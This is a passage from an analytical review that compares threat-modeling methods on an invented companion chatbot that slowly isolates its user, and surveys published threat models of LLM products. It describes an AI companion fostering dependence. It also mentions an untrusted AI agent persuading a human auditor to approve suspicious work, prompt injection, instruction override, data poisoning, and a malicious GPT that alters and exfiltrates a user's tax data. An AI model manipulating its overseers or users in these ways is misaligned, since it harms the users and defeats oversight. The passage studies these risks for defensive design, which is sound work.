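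| Access and infiltration | Anyone nearby can send messages or buy things through the owner's account | Spoofing; elevation of privilege | An attacker gives commands with a laser or installs fake firmware |
| Restrictions | The person who sets up the speaker gives another adult a child's account | Denial of service | An attacker trains the voice recognition on his own voice or removes the microphone |
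| Manipulation and tampering | Someone deletes alarms and appointments so that the owner thinks she is disorganized | Tampering | An attacker disconnects the mute button or hides a camera in the case |
| Surveillance | Someone listens in through a call that nobody has to answer | Information disclosure | An attacker obtains the history of commands and recordings |
| None | Nothing | Repudiation | Someone edits the logs to shift blame, or hides actions to gaslight another user |

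They also compare HARMS with LINDDUN, the privacy checklist from the previous section. Four of LINDDUN's seven threat types (linking, identifying, detecting and disclosure) correspond to surveillance in HARMS. The other three (non-repudiation, unawareness and non-compliance) have no equivalent there. LINDDUN also has no category for harassment, which is the best evidence that the older lists leave something out. For example, a harassing message that the speaker reads aloud exactly as sent violates no security property and reveals no secret.

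The other rows are weaker evidence. Four of the five HARMS elements have a counterpart in STRIDE, and the two analyses differ mostly in who the imagined attacker is. With STRIDE, Turk and colleagues often pictured someone with a screwdriver or a laser, and with HARMS they pictured someone who lives in the house. But they also found gaslighting with STRIDE, under repudiation, even though they argue earlier in the paper that it fits none of the older frameworks, so people who study domestic abuse can apparently identify gaslighting with either list.

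Turk and colleagues ran both the STRIDE and HARMS analyses themselves, on one device, and already knew what each list was supposed to find. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the results came from the checklists and how much from the researchers' own expertise. A product team without that expertise might do much worse with STRIDE, which would strengthen the case for HARMS, or might do badly with both.

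No independent test of HARMS seems to have appeared since. Turk and Talas (2026), in *Prevention of Interpersonal HARMS Through Threat Modelling*, recommend using it alongside STRIDE or LINDDUN and expect "minimal additional effort" for companies, but report no trial. The *Spy-oT* slides sort participants' discoveries under the five elements. This shows that the discoveries fit those categories, but not that the categories help people make them.

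The expectation of minimal effort looks optimistic for another reason. STRIDE pairs every threat with a property to protect, but Turk and colleagues name one for only two of their elements, authorization for access and privacy for surveillance. They say broad defenses against the rest are difficult to identify, so a team that found that a shared calendar could be used to gaslight someone would have to devise its own defense.

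Hutchings argues in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox* that the difficulty lies partly in the technology. A parent checking that a child has reached school and a man spying on his partner may use the same tracking feature in the same way. Software cannot infer which of them means well, so the company can't fix the weakness without breaking the feature. Hutchings wants designers to assume that any administrator may be hostile, turn on privacy protections by default, and make secret monitoring inconvenient. These measures help because they don't require the software to identify a user's intentions.

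### Shostack's reply

Shostack accepts much of this criticism. In *Who Are "We"?*, he traces the problem to the people he and his colleagues developed the methods for. He distinguishes "creator" threat modeling, done by a product's makers, from "analyst" threat modeling, done by people who had no part in making it. Creators can read the source code, question the people in charge and change the design. Analysts might be researchers, shoppers comparing products, or citizens whose government has just installed a camera. Microsoft needed a process that its own engineers could learn in an hour or two, so it designed its methods for people who already had technical skills and knew the system.

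Shostack illustrates the difference with a smart lock that belongs to Alice, whose abuser, Bob, knows her password or can demand it. If she limits Bob's access, the lock may notify him. Security designers would normally tell Alice to set a suitable policy for who may do what, but Shostack says this could earn her "a literal slap in the face". The lock's designers may find so many variations of the problem that they dismiss them all as an "edge case".

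For people in Alice's position, Shostack offers four different questions: "What have they delivered?", "How will it hurt us?", "Can we protect ourselves?" and "Should we even use it?" Someone without technical training can start with simple checks, such as whether the product works without an account, shows advertisements or could change what it does after an update. He has not yet tested how well people can use these questions and says that someone should.

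These questions would help Marta only if she asked them at the right time. In her first week with Hollis, nothing has happened yet, and "Should we even use it?" is easy to answer. By week twelve the app is her main confidant, so she is no longer a neutral judge. Her sister could probably answer better but has never seen the app.

The new questions also leave the work with the person at risk. Slupska and Tanczer make the same objection to the usual advice for survivors, which has them check the settings of one app after another. They call this "safety work", a term borrowed from the researchers Harris and Woodlock, and want manufacturers to take over more of the burden. Shostack's distinction explains why Alice gets so little from STRIDE, but not why the Hollis team fails. The team built the app, has the usage statistics and can change the notifications whenever it likes, yet it still overlooks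 Marta's friends.

### Getting the research used

HARMS and the smart lock model belong to human-centered threat modeling, a wider field that studies threats to people and treats those people as the experts on their own risks. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (Usman, Zou and Zappala, 2025) reports interviews with 23 researchers in the field about how they work and what happens to their findings.

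Several researchers had learned not to ask about threats directly. One team talked with participants for half an hour about habits that clearly concerned privacy, then asked what privacy meant to them and got almost no answer. Researchers instead ask about uncomfortable experiences or things that people dislike about a product. Marta would probably deny that Hollis had harmed her, but she could say when she last had dinner with her friends. Interviews are still limited because people do not always recognize a threat. One researcher met owners of smart televisions who did not know their sets were connected to the internet. Usman and colleagues conclude that participants' accounts need to be combined with expert knowledge.

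Getting the results used is harder. A typical study covers one community or organization, and its findings may not apply to others. Product teams rarely hear about the research, and the researchers often don't know whom to contact. The graduate students who do much of the work tend to leave once they have published it. One interviewee had recommended a feature in a paper and saw a major platform introduce something similar the following year, but didn't know whether the paper had influenced it.

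Two of the obstacles are directly relevant to harm that builds up. One researcher and a cryptographer tried to map the threats people had reported onto a diagram of devices and data flows, but gave up because they could not make it both accurate and meaningful. Threat modeling usually begins with such a diagram, so this suggests that the two traditions may not fit together easily. Researchers also sometimes avoid studies with several phases because participants drop out. A single interview can't follow a relationship as it changes, only record what someone remembers of it.

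The interviewees suggest giving companies shorter and more practical material, such as one-page summaries and sketches of screens. HARMS is already short and practical, with five words and a dozen or so questions that a team could work through in an afternoon. But it leaves out the survivors' stories in the research papers, which explain why the questions matter. Usman and colleagues interviewed researchers, a few of them in industry, about their own experience, so the study does not show whether product teams would use even the short version.

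### When the other party is the product

HARMS works well for Hollis as long as the threat is another person. Suppose Marta's partner can get into her account. The middle column of this table shows what the team might find. In the right-hand column, the team repeats the exercise with the app itself in the partner's place.

| Element | A partner with access to Marta's account | Hollis |
|---|---|---|
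| Harassment | He leaves cruel messages in the chat for her to find | Notifications reach her at work, but they are friendly and she likes them |
| Access and infiltration | He pressures her into sharing her password | She gave the app its access when she signed up |
| Restrictions | He changes the password or cancels the subscription | The free limit restricts her until she pays, but nothing prevents her from going to dinner |
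| Manipulation and tampering | He types in a quarrel that never happened, and the character later mentions it | The app uses what it has stored about her to bring her back |
| Surveillance | He reads what she has said about him | The app keeps everything she writes, and she knows that it does |

The middle column improves on the earlier STRIDE analysis because a partner who can demand the phone can easily get past a second login step. The team might let Marta lock individual conversations, or show her when and where someone last opened the chat, though she could need help to act on that information safely.

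In the right-hand column, only manipulation produces a clear finding. The definitions exclude most of the other harms. Marta feels no distress, so nothing counts as harassment, and she knows about the memory, so it doesn't count as surveillance. The questions are also written for harms between users, such as "Can users gaslight others through device features or information edits?", but Hollis is the product being used.

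The five elements also omit isolation, which is strange for a list about domestic abuse. Freed and colleagues heard of abusers who sent messages from a victim's account to damage her friendships. HARMS would lead a team to the stolen account and the false messages, but the lost friends would appear only as a consequence, if at all. In Marta's case, no account was stolen, and the only problem is the loss of friends.

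The team could rewrite the manipulation question as "Can the product use what it knows about people to change what they do?" The answer is yes for Hollis, but it is also yes for an app that reminds a diabetic to take her insulin. Hutchings's difficulty with care and control therefore returns in a new form, and this time no second person's motives could settle it, even in principle.

The UI-bound adversary does not carry over as a model of the abuser, because the company designs the interface and is not limited by it. The functionality-enabled adversary fits better. The participants in *Spy-oT* mostly started without a plan and discovered abuses by trying things out. The Hollis staff adjust the notifications in the same way, keeping whatever brings users back. They could arrive at a schedule that isolates people without anyone having planned it.

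Some countermeasures carry over too. Hollis could tell Marta whenever a notification draws on a private memory, much as the lock would notify residents when someone opened the log, and could ask for her approval before contacting her more often. The safety review that Freed and colleagues propose needs only a small change. A team member could play the character and try to separate Marta from her friends using only kind messages. If that took just half an hour, the team would find the risk hard to ignore.

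But the smart lock company is a third party in a dispute between two residents, so it can protect one from the other and lose very little. The Hollis company is itself one of the two parties and would be protecting Marta from its own product. In *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms*, Veitch, Shem and colleagues (2026) studied 257 privacy incidents from 2024 news reports in which the technology had worked as intended. They found that harm can be inherent in a system's purpose, so that a more private version with the same purpose still causes it, and that whoever was best placed to prevent the harm had the least incentive to do so. Because they excluded data breaches and technical faults, their sample cannot show how common such cases are. The finding about incentives does fit the Hollis company, where the staff who would have to act on a safety review also adjust the notifications to bring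 more users back.

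## The view that safety engineering fits these harms better

Security specialists and abuse researchers both begin with a person who misuses a product. Safety engineers begin with the harm and work backward, without assuming that anyone intended it or that anything broke. Supporters of this view think the approach suits Marta's case, because Hollis worked as designed and she still lost touch with her friends.

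### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe an accident on Washington state's car ferries. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device was working correctly when it disabled the rental cars during the crossing. The ferries also worked correctly, but the disabled cars blocked them until enough tow trucks arrived.

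An older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), could easily miss such an accident. Analysts list the parts of a system, consider how each could fail, and estimate how likely and how serious each failure would be. The Hollis team might find that the scheduler could send a notification twice or that the memory could return another user's secrets. Both faults are worth fixing, but neither happened to Marta. Leveson and Thomas argue that such methods work only if analysts can study the parts separately and no feedback loops connect them. Marta and the app form such a loop because her replies to notifications encourage the staff to keep sending them.

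A team could get more from FMEA by defining failure broadly. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of 28 AI systems as emotional companions, groups over-promising and fostering dependence into one serious type of failure. That type accounted for 1,155 of the 1,169 events in the most serious tier, while crisis-safety failures accounted for one. An FMEA that listed this type would point the Hollis team toward the right problem. But the team would still have to say which part had failed, and Hollis makes no promises in its replies to Marta.

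Supporters of the third view can therefore argue that relational harm resembles the ferry accident more than a burglary. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, a Virginia legislative report, attributes emotional and relational harms to complex interactions between people and machines. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the more general point that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to hazards.

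### From losses to hazards

Engineers in aviation, rail and the car industry use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method for analyzing accidents of this kind. Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, whether or not a part has failed.

Analysts using STPA start by listing the losses that stakeholders would find unacceptable. A loss can involve anything a stakeholder values, including things the designers don't control. The Hollis team could therefore list "a user loses her friendships" first and "her friends and relatives lose contact with her" second. The analysis can then start with Marta's friendships, which Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat left out.

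The team then looks for hazards, the system states that will lead to these losses if the surroundings are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant. Its engineers cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. In Hollis's case, the team similarly cannot control tired evenings or friends who don't insist.

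A hazard must also be a state that the designers never want. "Aircraft in flight" doesn't count, although it could lead to a loss, because flying is what aircraft are for. The team likewise can't list "the user is attached to the character", because attachment is what the company sells. It also can't write "the user is attached to an unsafe degree", because Leveson and Thomas want analysts to specify what "unsafe" means when they define the hazard. Two hazards that might qualify are "Hollis draws the user into chats during time she had set aside for other people" and "Hollis contacts the user more often while she is seeing less of other people". The second describes two trends, so no one could detect it from a single message.

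### Who controls what, and on what feedback

In the second step, the team draws a control structure, a diagram that shows who acts on what to achieve a goal and how they learn whether their actions worked. A data flow diagram also has arrows between the staff, the software and the user, but it doesn't distinguish instructions from measurements. The table below gives the control structure for Hollis in words.

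| Controller | Acts on | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | The scheduler and the chat service | Adjust the notifications; write the character's instructions | The number of users who return each day |
| Scheduler | Marta's habits | Sends a notification or waits | The time since her last message |
| Chat service and its language model | Marta's habits | Replies | Her next message and the stored memory |
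| Marta | Her own use of the app | Opens it, ignores it or cancels | How she feels, and what her friends and sister tell her |

The company arguably controls Marta in Leveson and Thomas's sense, even though it has no authority over her. They warn that influence alone is not control, which for them involves purposeful decisions toward a goal and usually some authority. The company wants Marta to return, acts to bring that about and measures the result. Control in this sense doesn't require obedience, since pilots can disregard air traffic control when safety demands it. Leveson and Thomas add that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference to the results of the analysis.

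The last column shows the main problem. The staff learn how often users return but nothing about users' wellbeing. Marta's own feedback also gets worse, because she has stopped seeing the people most likely to tell her that she has changed.

Missing feedback can cause damage even when everyone is competent. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The best remedy was to change the software so that pilots felt the dip, because stronger pedals or more training would not have addressed the cause.

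The Hollis staff are worse off than those pilots, because their one signal may be misleading as well as incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research that found a correlation between heavy use and signs of emotional dependence. The correlation doesn't show which causes the other, but because of it the staff could mistake a growing hazard for success.

### Time and unsafe actions

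In the third step, the team considers four ways each control action could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The controller might not brake on landing, might brake during takeoff, might brake too late after touchdown, or might release the brakes before the aircraft has slowed enough. Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete". The table applies them to Hollis.

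| Type of unsafe action | Possible finding for Hollis |
|---|---|
| Not taking an action | The character doesn't suggest another date when Marta says she is too tired for dinner |
| Taking an action | The scheduler sends a notification during her Thursday dinner |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | The staff review the notifications only after users have dropped their friends |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The scheduler keeps up its reminders for weeks while Marta is canceling plans |

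The last two types are about timing, which none of STRIDE's six categories covers. The team must also state the context that makes an action unsafe, which can include previous actions. For example, a fifth notification in a week can be unsafe even if the first was harmless.

But the method doesn't guarantee that a team will notice slow harm. "Continuing too long" applies only to actions that have a duration, and a notification is a single event. An analyst who considers notifications one at a time could reasonably write "not applicable" in the last row. To find the problem, the analyst has to treat the whole run of reminders as one action, or notice that Hollis has no command for ending it. Leveson and Thomas advise teams to check every "not applicable", which may help, but someone still has to think of looking at weeks of reminders together.

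### Causes and constraints

The fourth step is to explain why an unsafe action might occur. Suppose the scheduler keeps reminding Marta while she cancels plans. It does so because its rule considers only how long she has been silent. The staff keep that rule because they measure only returns and so believe that a returning user is a satisfied one. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI systems, also tells analysts to look for missing feedback loops and mistaken beliefs. Leveson and Thomas include rules that become inadequate over time among the causes, so the team could also find that a schedule suited to Marta's first week no longer suits her tenth.

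STPA turns findings into constraints, which state what the system must or must not do. The Hollis team might derive three:

1. The scheduler must not send notifications during time that the user has reserved for other people.
2. If a user's daily messages double within a set number of weeks, the scheduler must stop its reminders until she asks for them again.
3. The staff must not keep a change to the notifications until they have checked its effect on something other than use, such as how often users see their friends.

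These constraints are more specific than anything the team had for step 5 of the misuse case. If Marta's use rose steadily, it doubled by about the third week, roughly four weeks before she first skipped dinner. The second constraint could therefore have taken effect in time. Like an alarm at 150 messages a day, it would also catch users who were just enjoying the app. Leveson and Thomas often write "TBD" (to be determined) where a constraint needs a number, such as how many seconds after touchdown the brakes must engage. An aircraft engineer can calculate that from the plane's speed and the runway's length, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for friendships.

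To supply the missing feedback, as the third constraint requires, the company would have to ask Marta about her social life and store her answers. A leak of the account data would then be even more harmful than the one the team feared when it used STRIDE.

### What happened when researchers tried it on AI

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a set of proposed safeguards around an AI agent that its developer does not trust. Mylius identified technical, human and organizational causes that a less structured approach might miss, including some that arise while every process runs as designed. In one scenario, staff delay a shutdown because they are under commercial pressure to finish their research.

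In another scenario, a human auditor checks the agent's work. Because the company doesn't rotate its auditors, the agent can get to know one of them and persuade that person to approve something suspicious. Using STPA, an analyst therefore found a harm that depends on a history of interactions, in a product unrelated to companionship. The evidence is limited, however. Mylius studied one case without data from a real company and does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. The safety argument used for comparison was a sketch, not meant to be exhaustive.

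In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analyze a more ordinary product, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They argue that hazard analysis can anticipate harms well beyond injury, such as political polarization or the loss of skills, and that developers have no excuse for skipping it. With help from an LLM, they listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. They would not otherwise have anticipated some of these hazards, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas.

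Even 50 hazards is several times the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend. Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three, and they admit that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. The LLM suggested the hazards in minutes for less than $2, but people still had to judge which ones mattered. Mylius gives a more encouraging example from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents. Those incidents concerned a service's reliability, which is easier to measure than loneliness.

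The trail example also shows that the analysis depends heavily on whose losses a team lists. Hong and colleagues counted weak personalization as a hazard, and one of their remedies was to let users connect their social media accounts. That may be harmless in a hiking app, but it would give Hollis more private details to put in its notifications. Leveson and Thomas allow management to define the losses, so the growth team could enter "users stop coming back", follow all four steps correctly and derive a constraint that requires more reminders.

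### Tracing traits back to causes and forward to harms

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) supplies some of the subject knowledge that STPA lacks. It describes 18 potentially harmful traits, four of them in detail, and includes a graph linking common causes to each trait and each trait to the harms it might produce. The 11 harms include reduced autonomy and poorer human relationships, so a team could use them as a first list of losses.

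One of the traits is that the relationship has no natural endpoint. A dinner with friends ends when the restaurant closes, and a friendship can end when someone moves away, but a companion app can continue indefinitely. Knox and colleagues attribute this partly to the technology and partly to the commercial incentive to keep users. They also blame design cycles that are too short for designers to observe the later stages of a relationship. A two-week trial of Hollis would have ended about five weeks before Marta skipped her first dinner.

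Another cause is that designers put what a user wants now over what she wants on reflection. Knox and colleagues compare this to giving a cigarette to someone who wants to smoke but also wants to quit. Marta may want both to chat tonight and to keep her friends. The graph also shows the effects of endless relationships, which are isolation, lost time and money, and lower wellbeing.

Every link in the graph is a hypothesis. Knox and colleagues included a trait if they found it plausibly harmful, and they drew on science fiction as well as real incidents and expert discussions. They suggest testing the links, for example in randomized trials. By their definition, a companion harms someone if she ends up worse off than she would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. For Marta, the second comparison might be with a version of Hollis that tells her to enjoy the dinner and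 says it will be there when she gets back.

Their graph also omits loops, because they chose to give little attention to harms that feed back into causes. Leaving them out makes the graph easier to read, but Marta's case probably contains such a loop. As she sees less of her friends, she has more empty evenings to fill with the app. A team could use the graph to decide which harms to look for and a control structure to show how those harms reinforce each other.

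### What the view has yet to show

A limited search of research papers, medical literature and the web found no published STPA or FMEA of a companion or mental health chatbot, although it did not cover related methods or the risk-management standard for medical devices. The nearest examples concern other products. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024), for instance, covers a question-answering tool for military planners. The claim that safety engineering fits relational harm better is therefore based on how well its concepts match the problem, and no one seems to have compared the results.

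STPA may also not be the right safety method for gradual harm. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI company might lose control of its own coding agents. They rejected FMEA because it concentrates on individual parts. They used STPA, but added the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to examine how safeguards erode slowly. FRAM traces how ordinary variation in daily work can build into a hazard without any single control failing, which is close to what happened over Marta's twelve weeks. Carlucci and colleagues also expect different analysts to reach different results from the same material, so one Hollis team might list Marta's friends among the stakeholders and another might not.

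A security engineer would have a different objection, that hazard analysis can miss people who adapt on purpose. Unlike a wet runway, these people can study the safety constraints and look for ways around them. Leveson and Thomas cover security by having analysts consider, for each cause, whether an adversary could have produced it, for instance by faking a sensor reading. This adds attackers to the list of causes but gives analysts little help in predicting what an attacker would try next. Mylius's untrusted agent shows that STPA can include a hostile party if the analyst already suspects one.

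The growth manager from the abuse case "Sell by guilt" could satisfy the first two Hollis constraints without changing the plan. The guilt-inducing notification would go out at a permitted hour, to a user whose message count was stable. The third constraint might expose the plan, but the manager could survey users about their friends in the first week, before anything had changed. An analyst who wrote the abuse case would be more likely to anticipate this, because they would have started from what the manager wants.

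## What published threat models of LLM products found and left out

Hollis is an invented product, and an analyst who already knows what happened to Marta can find it with most methods. Published threat models better show what security specialists write down without knowing the answer in advance. Several cover products built on LLMs, and one covers companion apps. The threat models are bound to have gaps, because people who use these methods miss many threats even in ordinary software.

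### Tests on ordinary software

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, set out to measure how many threats people find with STRIDE in an hour, how many of those are wrong, and how many they overlook. The 57 participants were final-year master's students in computer science, from three successive years of the same course. They analyzed an online newspaper system where journalists write and edit articles, subscribers read them, and advertisers place ads matched to each reader's interests.

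The students had about 50 pages of documentation, including 30 use cases. They applied STRIDE using standard lists of attacks and recorded the results in Sindre and Opdahl's misuse case template. In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams on a version with no security mechanisms. In the third year, the other 16 analyzed a similar system that already controlled who could log in and what they could do.

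Scandariato and colleagues concluded that STRIDE is easy enough to learn but fairly time-consuming, and that its users miss many threats. The participants were students, and experienced analysts might do better. But the students had chosen an optional course, so a lack of interest probably doesn't explain the result.

Researchers must decide which threats exist before they can count the ones a team overlooked. Scandariato and colleagues describe threat modeling as a search for what a "malicious agent" might do to misuse a system. Suppose the newspaper's ads had taken advantage of grieving readers. If no malicious agent took part, a team that failed to notice this would not be counted as missing a threat. So even a perfect score would not show that a team could find relational harm.

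Sindre and Opdahl have compared misuse cases with attack trees, diagrams that start from an attacker's goal and branch into ways of reaching it. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014), which they wrote with two colleagues, reports an experiment with practitioners at their own workplace. The practitioners tended to find more threats with attack trees, as students had in two earlier experiments. The finding is more credible because Sindre and Opdahl invented misuse cases.

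The one advantage of misuse cases was that they tended to direct people toward threats from earlier stages of development. This could matter for Hollis, since the company may have decided before anyone wrote code to measure success by returning users. Attack trees would be hard to use for Marta's case anyway, because they have to start from an attacker's goal.

What analysts find may also depend on when they consider risk. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in industry. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether each attack was feasible. Those who considered it last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. Both groups found high-priority threats at the same rate, presumably because the first group spent longer on the task.

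A team that ranks threats at the start of its process might discard Marta's isolation early, because no single evening looks serious and there is no attack whose feasibility the team could discuss. If the team had identified her isolation as a threat, leaving the ranking until the end would at least ensure that it was written down.

### STRIDE applied to LLM products

*Threat Modeling LLM Applications* is the simplest of the published analyses. GTKlondike, a cybersecurity consultant, wrote it with input from the AI Village, a community interested in AI security. It diagrams a hypothetical product with four parts: outside sources of text such as users and web pages, the LLM, functions on the company's server, and private data. Three trust boundaries separate the LLM from the other parts.

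GTKlondike distrusts both what enters the LLM from the outside world and what the LLM sends back. Security teams traditionally distrust what users type, but an attacker could also get the LLM to return malicious code. A team that followed this advice for Hollis would at least examine the replies to Marta, but it would be looking for harmful code and would find none in a sympathetic message about a quiet evening.

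The exercise found seven vulnerabilities, including ones that let users override the model's instructions or obtain private data through it. Only one, people typing confidential information into chatbots, comes from ordinary behavior. GTKlondike recommends educating users when they sign up and reminding them whenever they connect. Marta confides in Hollis on purpose, so she would probably dismiss the reminder and carry on.

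GTKlondike defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger. GTKlondike leaves made-up answers off the list of vulnerabilities on the grounds that an LLM works by predicting likely text, and that this is a feature, not a bug. By the same reasoning, a team could leave out Hollis's warmth and memory, which are features the company advertises.

#### Ranking threats with DREAD

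In *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications*, Tete (2024) examined LLM-Doctor, a doctor's assistant that relies on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Tete used STRIDE to find threats and DREAD to rank them. DREAD stands for damage (how much harm a successful attack would cause), reproducibility (how reliably someone could repeat it), exploitability (how easy it is to carry out), affected users (how many people it would affect), and discoverability (how easily someone could find the weakness). Teams commonly score each factor and average the scores to decide which threats to deal with first.

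Tete names all five factors but rates only damage, reproducibility and exploitability, using high, medium and low instead of numbers. Tete rates denial of service high on all three, and elevation of privilege high on damage but low on the other two, partly because an attacker might need to combine several weaknesses. These ratings are Tete's own judgment, without data on how often such attacks succeed. They would fit almost any program that contains an LLM, since none of the six entries mentions doctors or patients.

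DREAD would be awkward for Marta's case even with all five factors. Exploitability has no clear meaning when nobody has to carry out an attack. The number of affected users might be the most useful factor, because the same scheduler sends notifications to everyone, but Tete leaves it and one other factor unrated. Discoverability would count in the wrong direction. Weaknesses that are hard to find normally get a lower score because attackers may never come across them, but slow isolation is more dangerous when it is hard to notice, since neither Marta nor the company then does anything to stop it.

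#### A healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, criticize Tete's analysis for not linking threats to particular components. Their own diagram is much more detailed, with 5 outside entities, 7 processes, 4 data stores, 33 data flows and 8 trust boundaries. It shows an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors, using patient records to personalize the answers.

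Nagaraja and Bahsi look for three kinds of threat. Conventional threats include stolen passwords and flooded servers. Adversarial threats target the model itself, for example by copying it. "Conversational" threats are attempts to manipulate the model through its input. This category doesn't include effects on the person having the conversation, so it doesn't cover Marta's case.

Their use of trust boundaries also explains how a detailed diagram can miss relational harm. They treat the components inside a boundary as trusted and generally don't analyze them directly, concentrating on data that crosses between zones. In the Hollis diagram, the memory and the notification scheduler are inside the same boundary. An analyst who followed this rule would give little attention to how the scheduler uses Marta's memories to bring her back, because that data stays in the trusted zone until it reaches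 her as a friendly message.

Nagaraja and Bahsi also exclude overreliance, one of ten threats to LLM applications listed by OWASP, an organization that promotes software security. They say they are not concerned with hallucination and assume that the LLM's answers are trustworthy. Their analysis would not cover a patient who gradually stopped seeing her doctor because the assistant always had time for her, even if every answer was correct. For lack of space, they published the threats to only one component of each type, but the exclusion applies to their full list.

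#### Custom GPTs

*A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough practical testing. It covers custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up for particular purposes, such as checking tax forms. The paper identifies five channels through which a custom GPT exchanges data: conversation, files, the network, commands that run programs, and logins to other services.

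A STRIDE analysis of custom GPTs found 26 attack vectors and partially or fully validated 19 in practice. Some were tested only in part because a complete test was difficult or might have affected the real system. In one example, a malicious GPT corrects the grammar of a tax form while changing the user's social security number and sending the data to an outsider.

Tao and colleagues organize the attacks by who is malicious. Their diagram has four squares, one for each combination of a benign or malicious GPT with a benign or malicious user. Three of the squares become threat models: a malicious GPT attacks a benign user, a malicious user attacks a benign GPT or its other users, and a malicious GPT and a malicious user share harmful material. The fourth square, where both are benign, shows only harmless questions and answers. Marta and Hollis belong in that square, if "benign" means that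 nobody intends harm.

Some of the 26 attacks do take time. A malicious user can tamper with a GPT's files so that other people later receive the altered version. A malicious GPT can also behave normally until someone makes a particular request. Tao and colleagues note that ChatGPT's operator cannot easily watch for malicious users, because chats are supposed to be private. A company trying to watch for users in Marta's position would face the same problem.

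#### A review of the literature

In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) began with 2,217 search results and ended with 198 references on attacks against LLM systems and defenses. They searched for terms such as "attack", "jailbreak" and "privacy", removed publications that were not explicitly about security or privacy, and put safety and ethics concerns outside their scope. A study of lonely chatbot users would probably have been removed early, so the review's size is not evidence that relational harm is rare.

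Moia and colleagues describe each product by seven design choices, including where its training data comes from, whether users share the same model, and whether the product continues to learn from user feedback. The last of these could represent part of what happens at Hollis, where the staff adjust the notifications according to who returns. But Moia and colleagues present feedback as a way to keep a model in line with its developers' objectives, and the feedback at Hollis does this if the objective is more returning users.

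They also write that a chatbot's user fully controls what the LLM receives. This is not true of Hollis, which reads Marta's stored memories before each reply.

#### What the analyses have in common

| Analysis | System | What it protects | Threats listed | Does any threat need more than one session? | Does any threat harm the user's emotional life? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTKlondike | A hypothetical LLM product with server functions and private data | The model's instructions, private data and internal services | Seven vulnerabilities, such as prompt injection | Not explicitly, though stored chats could leak later | No |
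| Tete | A doctor's assistant that uses an outside LLM | Sensitive data, the model's output and the service | One broad threat for each letter of STRIDE, plus attacks such as data poisoning | Yes, poisoned training data takes effect later | No |
| Nagaraja and Bahsi | A healthcare assistant with patient records | The confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system | Conventional, adversarial and conversational attacks on each type of component | Yes, an altered record could mislead later care | No |
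| Tao and colleagues | Custom GPTs | Users' data and accounts, and developers' instructions and files | 26 attack vectors | Yes, one user can tamper with files that others receive later | Only a brief mention of disturbing content |
| Moia and colleagues | LLM systems in general, including chatbots and agents | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Attacks from the research literature, ranked by severity | Yes, poisoned training data takes effect later | Outside the scope |

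Four of the five analyses include threats that take more than one session, so STRIDE does not confine analysts to single exchanges. In each of these threats, though, only data lasts from one session to the next, such as a poisoned training set or a tampered file, and someone could in principle find and repair it. Marta's habit also lasts between sessions, but it isn't in any of the data stores.

The nearly empty last column suggests that a team copying a published example would be unlikely to add the missing threats on its own. It doesn't prove that analysts can't find emotional harm with STRIDE, because these analysts were looking for attacks and most studied products that nobody would treat as a friend.

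Automation could make this worse. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes a tool in which an LLM writes threat models from documents about the product and earlier threat models of the same or similar products. If those earlier models leave out relational harm, the new ones probably will too. The paper also notes that there is no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model, and that nobody has empirically validated methods for LLM applications in industry. Companies therefore don't yet have a standard test that would reveal the omission.

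### A threat model of companion apps

*Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) is the closest published match to Hollis. Its threat model covers two kinds of threats. Application-level threats come from the app itself and may harm its users, whether or not the company intends this. User-level threats come from people who exploit the app's features to harm someone else, who may never have used the app.

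The first part goes further than the five STRIDE analyses by treating the product as a possible source of harm even when nobody is attacking it, so Hollis would qualify.

#### Finding and testing the apps

In October 2025, Brigham and colleagues searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend". They kept apps that advertised a lasting character, free conversation and AI-generated replies, and dropped those that offered only task-focused characters such as a tattoo designer. After removing duplicates, they had 489 apps.

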